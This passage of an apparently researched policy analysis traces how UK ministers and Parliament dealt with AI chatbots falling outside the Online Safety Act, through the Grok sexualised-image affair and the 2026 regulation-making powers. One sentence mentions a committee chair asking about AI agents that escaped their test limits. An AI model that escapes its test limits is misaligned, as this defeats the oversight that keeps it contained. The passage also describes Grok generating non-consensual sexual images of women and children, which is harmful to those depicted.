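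Narayan told her that chatbots involving "live search and user-to-user engagement" were in scope. The "and" was misleading, because a chatbot needs only one of those functions to come under the Act. He said the government was continuing to review the Act's scope and would report to the House the findings of work that Kendall had commissioned. He did not say whether a chatbot's advice could fall outside the Act, and he did not answer her question about enforcement, though he had told the previous questioner that he wanted enforcement to be robust.

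The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then said that the law did not cover one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms happened, and asked whether Narayan would work with Ofcom on the problem. Narayan did not dispute this description of the law. He replied, "Of course we will," and promised to report at the earliest opportunity.

On 25 November Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the commissioned work more cautiously, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. She said Kendall had asked the department to see what gaps, "if any", there were in the Act's coverage.

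### Kendall's statement of 3 December

Eight days later, Kendall dropped the "if any" and told MPs that officials had informed her that the Act did not cover some AI applications. She said she was "especially worried" about children forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. "I will act to fill these gaps," she said, according to Resultsense (2025), a site that summarises AI news.

Resultsense reported that Kendall made these remarks to the Commons science and technology committee, which Onwurah chairs. Hersey (2025), in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*, likewise described an evidence session with a parliamentary committee that day. Kendall therefore most likely made the promise in oral evidence to Onwurah's committee rather than in a speech to the whole House. Narayan later confirmed the date in a written answer, on Parallel Parliament, but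 said only that Kendall had spoken "in Parliament".

Kendall also called on Ofcom to use its existing powers to make chatbots safe for children. UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots* (2025) dated that call to Wednesday evening, but MLex had published Hersey's article on the committee session just after five o'clock, so Kendall may have made the call separately from the session that day.

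The Technology Secretary promised to act, possibly through new legislation if the gaps required it. The accounts mention no bill, timetable or definition of the chatbots that a new law would cover. Still, she had accepted that the Act left out some AI services, less than seven weeks after her government rejected new legislation because it said the Act already covered them.

Her department's written answers, recorded on Parallel Parliament, were more cautious. On 8 December Narayan wrote that the government "is considering how AI chatbots interact with the Act" and would act where evidence showed a need. The MP had also asked what proportion of chatbots in the UK used search, which would have shown roughly how many fell outside the Act, but Narayan gave no figure. When the MP asked again, Narayan replied on 15 December that chatbots with search came under the Act because they actively searched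 the live web. By 22 December the department was saying that the government would "further consider" the role of chatbots.

Kendall's appeal to Ofcom could help only with chatbots that the Act already covered. On 24 December, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited a measure with the same limit. He had made encouraging self-harm a priority offence, one of the crimes that regulated services must do most to prevent, but closed chatbots were not regulated services.

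MPs continued to press the government in a December debate on a petition to repeal the Act. *Platforms face UK inquiry on addictive design; ministers reaffirm chatbot concerns* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that they spent the debate discussing gaps in the law, including how it applies to chatbots. The government did not announce firmer plans until 2026.

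## Letters, the Grok images and the commitments of 2026

Around the turn of the year, people used Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images, according to a letter with 48 signatures reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). Kendall's *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) cited reports of criminal imagery of children as young as 11. In December her department had said only that it would "further consider" chatbots, but by mid-February the government had promised to change the law.

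### Onwurah's letters and Kendall's reply

On 9 January Onwurah wrote to Kendall and to Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, about the Grok images. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the letters that afternoon as *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026) and *Correspondence from Chair to Chief Executive of Ofcom* (2026). The letter to Kendall concerned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Kendall was also pressing Ofcom. In her *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, she said she expected an update in "days not weeks" and reminded xAI, the company behind Grok, that the Act includes a power to block services in the UK.

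Kendall replied to Onwurah on 12 January, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply two days later. She said the government's planned ban on nudification tools would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to make fake nude images without consent. MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reported Onwurah's warning that such a ban might miss a multi-purpose chatbot such as Grok. The offence Parliament passed in April may be wider. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes it as covering programs and services used to create purported intimate images, and mentions no sole-purpose test. It is still unclear whether the offence would cover Grok.

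Kendall also wrote in her letter that the Act was designed to deal with abuse of this kind. In the Commons the same day, Onwurah called that "overly generous to the previous Government", which had passed the Act, and said its protections did not cover generative AI. She asked Kendall to accept the committee's recommendations and plug the gaps. According to Parallel Parliament, Kendall answered that she had read the committee's work in detail, that her officials had found gaps, and that she wanted to plug them, "including by legislating, if that is necessary". Narayan had promised in November to report the findings of this work to the House. Kendall reported that there were gaps but did not say what they were.

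Kendall was closer to the truth about images that people posted on X. X is a user-to-user service, so the Act's illegal-content duties applied to those images, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation into X by 16 January, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Onwurah had a stronger case about the tool that made the images. The law firm JMW noted in *Non-consensual intimate images* that Ofcom could not investigate xAI. The Act requires at most an age check for an image that a closed chatbot makes and nobody shares.

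Ofcom replied to Onwurah on 13 January, in a letter that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 21 January. Ofcom sent her further information about Grok in early February, and the committee published it on 2 March.

### The promise of February

On 15 February Sir Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced that the government would extend the Act's rules to more chatbots. It planned to do this by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* presented the plan as a consequence of the Grok affair.

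Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) described an amendment that would require chatbot providers outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. In the government's own, weaker wording, quoted by Pinsent Masons, the amendment was "to allow the government to require" this. Companies would therefore have no new duty until ministers used that power.

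Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive. He has a point about tailoring, because a duty to take down a post makes little sense for a reply that a model writes once, for one person. The relevant question is whether the company could have prevented the reply. Tailored rules would need careful drafting, but that is not much of a reason to leave chatbots out of the law.

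In a Commons debate on protecting children online on 24 February, Onwurah agreed with an intervention by the Liberal Democrat MP Monica Harding, who said the Act should cover chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Harm* (2026). Onwurah repeated her committee's case for rules based on lasting principles, and asked ministers to reconsider its rejected recommendations or explain why they still would not adopt them. She welcomed the government's willingness to consider including chatbots. Her committee had asked for protection from harmful as well as illegal content, but she did not point out that the promised amendment covered only illegal content.

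Her committee took evidence on age limits for social media on 11 March. Five days later it opened a follow-up to its misinformation inquiry, which UK Parliament lists as *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). Onwurah had told MPs that the committee would use the follow-up to question the large social media and technology companies about their progress over the past year.

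### How Parliament passed the power

The House of Lords debated the government's amendment 429B on 18 March. Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, said its very broad power was "not matched by substance". According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot or address harms to children, and that it explicitly covered only illegal content. She also said that a child entrapped by a chatbot had nowhere to turn, because Ofcom had no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police had no perpetrator to pursue.

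The Lords went further than the government that day, approving amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as the law firm RPC explained in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation under the Online Safety Act to criminal liability. Osborne Clarke's account of the final Act lists new offences for tools that generate child abuse images and intimate images, but no general offence for unsafe chatbots.

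On 14 April Sarah Jones, the minister handling the bill in the Commons, defended the government's power, which was by then Lords amendment 367. She said that chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images or face enforcement by Ofcom, according to Parallel Parliament. The amendment itself placed no such duty on any chatbot, though later regulations might.

Another objection was that ministers would write the rules. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quoted a critic who saw a problem in using such wide-ranging ministerial powers. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, so MPs who wanted stronger protection for children would have little chance to add it. However, ministers could act faster because they could change the Act without another bill.

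### What section 248 allows

The bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of that Act, except its definition of harm, to reduce risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, "no matter what proportion" of its content is AI-generated. A closed companion app such as Juno would qualify, and so would many photo editors and office programs. Kidron was right that the word "chatbot" has no definition, but this broad test is better than one that a company could avoid by calling its product something else. It also suits Onwurah's wish for rules that last. The drawback is that companies with low-risk products will not know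 whether they are exempt until ministers publish regulations.

Under section 216A, ministers can give AI services the same illegal-content duties as social networks and search engines. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and let users report it and complain. Ministers can also apply rules on fraudulent advertising and on reporting child sexual abuse material, charge companies fees, and let Ofcom demand information and impose fines. They can set size thresholds for AI services, which would create something like the category that the committee wrongly thought in 2025 determined whether the Act covered a service.

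The list of duties that ministers can extend omits the children's duties in sections 11 and 12 of the Online Safety Act. The list is not exhaustive, but regulations must still be made to reduce risks from illegal content or priority offences. Encouraging serious self-harm is a priority offence, so an extreme version of Juno's diet plan might count as illegal. But much advice that promotes disordered eating is lawful, and section 216A would not require Juno's company to keep it from a 15-year-old.

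Section 248 has been in force since 29 April, but it only gives ministers a power to make regulations. Osborne Clarke wrote that the law "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. Section 249 requires the Secretary of State, by 31 December 2026, either to lay draft regulations before Parliament or to report on progress towards making them. A minister can meet that deadline by explaining that the regulations are not ready.

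### A separate power over children's access

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* also became law on 29 April. Its section 70 adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers require specified internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to protect them from harm, whether or not the harm involves illegal content. The law firm Stephenson Harwood suggested in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* that section 214A might therefore help with dangerous but lawful replies from chatbots. The firm's examples were encouragement of suicide and self-harm, but such encouragement can be a crime, so lawful dieting advice would be a better example.

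Ministers could use section 214A to bar under-16s from companion apps, limit their time on them, or switch off particular features for them. These measures would control who can use Juno and how, but would not oblige its company to make its answers safer for children still using it.

Part 3 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to use the power after a consultation called "Growing up in the online world", but she can make whatever provision she considers appropriate and can decide that chatbots need no rules. The consultation ran from 2 March to 26 May and covered, among other things, minimum ages, time limits and restricted features for AI chatbots.

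### The committee's letter and the replies of June

Onwurah responded to the consultation in *Consultation on “Growing up in the online world”* (2026), a letter to Kendall and Narayan dated 29 April, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 15 May. She wrote that the Act's gaps for "AI Chatbots using closed databases" must be identified and filled, and that this would require amending the Act. On 29 April, section 248 gave ministers the power to make some of those amendments by regulation, but she did not mention this power.

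"Closed databases" is imprecise, because a chatbot can answer from its trained model without searching any database. Onwurah still identified the gap more clearly in one sentence than her committee had in its whole 2025 chapter on generative AI. She also proposed a better test of scope, based on what a service does. She wrote that any new rules should cover every service that lets people comment or "directly interact with a person or an AI", which would plainly include Juno. She did not repeat the four duties, but she asked for all services to be safe by design and for companies to show that they were blocking young people from legal but harmful content.

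Onwurah asked for an answer by 27 May. Kendall replied on 2 June, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published her letter on 10 June. On 5 June Narayan was still telling an MP that the Act required "some AI chatbots" to protect their users, according to Parallel Parliament. The committee also published two letters Narayan sent it that month, *Correspondence from Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) and a second letter of 16 June. Both were about Ofcom's codes, which do not apply to closed chatbots.

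In May, Kendall told MPs that she would bring forward proposals before the summer and intended to pass any necessary legislation by the end of the year (Westminster Brief, *Child Protection Online*). On 15 June the government announced a ban on social media companies serving under-16s. That morning, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that Starmer was expected to include curbs on chatbots.

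In a letter to Onwurah dated 29 June, Kendall said that regulations for the ban would go before Parliament by the end of 2026 and the full regime would take effect by early 2027. She also discussed chatbot regulation, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026). The summary gives dates only for the social media measures. It records a promise of more measures in July, but the government changed that month.

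### A new government and the position in December

In July 2026 Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and the government announced that it would abolish DSIT. It split the department's work between the Cabinet Office, a larger business department and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Narayan became Minister for AI, attending Cabinet. Onwurah wrote to congratulate him on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked about AI agents that had escaped their test limits and about a possible conflict of interest at a research agency. She did not ask about chatbots and the Online Safety Act.

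Responsibility for online safety went to the culture department. Lisa Nandy, its Secretary of State, announced on 8 September that the government would legislate to make large technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices. Apps used by children would also have to stop children from seeing or sharing nudity. The rule for apps might cover image-generating chatbots, but Nandy did not mention chatbots in her statement (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

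Ian Murray, who spoke for the government in the February debate, is now the minister responsible for online safety. On 16 November he laid changes to Ofcom's codes before Parliament, including measures to detect child sexual abuse images and ban users who generate them. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) still described the Act as placing duties on user-to-user and search services, as Woodhouse had in October. The government does not appear to have laid any draft regulations under section 216A by early December, so a closed Juno still has no illegal-content duties.

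Children use AI chatbots more than adults do. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that two thirds of adults used chatbots and that both groups turned to them for companionship.

Onwurah still chairs the committee, as *Science committee endorses Christopher Smith for next chair of Research England* (Salmon, 2026) confirmed on 27 November. But with DSIT gone, it is now the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, according to *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (Research Agenda, 2026). She can still question ministers in the Commons, but her committee no longer shadows the department in charge of the Act.

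### The new powers and the four duties

The two Acts of April 2026 would let ministers impose parts of what the committee recommended in July 2025.

| Duty the committee wanted | What ministers can now require | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of prompts and replies and report to Ofcom | A risk assessment for illegal content | Lawful content that is harmful or misleading |
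| Explain to Ofcom how the model treats sensitive topics and what guardrails it has | Answers to Ofcom's requests for information about illegal content | A general duty to explain the model |
| Let users give feedback, complain and flag replies | Reporting and complaints systems for illegal content | The same for lawful but harmful replies |
| Keep harmful or inappropriate replies from children | Limits on children's access to a service or its features | A duty to make replies safe for children who can use the service |

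The last row matters most for Juno's 15-year-old. Ministers could keep the teenager out of the app, but unless the diet plan was illegal, neither power would make the company stop Juno from writing such plans for the children it admits.

### How much Onwurah's pressure contributed

Kendall first promised to fill the gaps on 3 December, before the Grok affair, so the scandal cannot explain her promise. Onwurah was also not the only person asking. 5Rights had called for tighter rules before her committee reported, and MPs were raising cases of chatbots prompting young people to harm themselves. Peers had proposed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill before the Grok affair. One of them, amendment 479, was meant to settle whether generative AI counted as a search service, according to Parallel Parliament. On 12 November Narayan revealed that Kendall had already commissioned work on the gaps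 when Onwurah asked her question, so the question did not prompt the review.

The earlier work of Onwurah's committee may have influenced the government. It had put Ofcom's and the minister's conflicting answers on the public record, and Kendall most likely made her December promise while giving evidence to the committee. In January, Kendall thanked the committee immediately before describing the gaps her officials had found. Ministers routinely thank committee chairs, so this is modest evidence of influence, but it is more direct than anything linking the December promise to a particular campaign.

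Grok explains what happened next much better. In five weeks Kendall went from saying she would legislate "if that is necessary" to promising an amendment, and Sarah Jones justified the resulting power to MPs by talking about Grok and intimate images. The pressure in those weeks came from many sources. Helen Hayes, who chairs the Commons Education Committee, also wrote to Dawes, according to FE News' *MPs ‘deeply alarmed’ by Grok AI images, says Education Committee Chair*. The letter with 48 signatures followed on 3 February.

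The scandal probably shaped the content of the power too. Sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images are illegal, so a power over illegal content responded to the public outcry. It did much less to address the committee's concerns about misinformation and lawful material that harms children. The government would probably have taken a similar power in the spring of 2026 even if Onwurah had not held her inquiry. Her influence is easier to see in Kendall's admission, before the scandal, that the Act had gaps.
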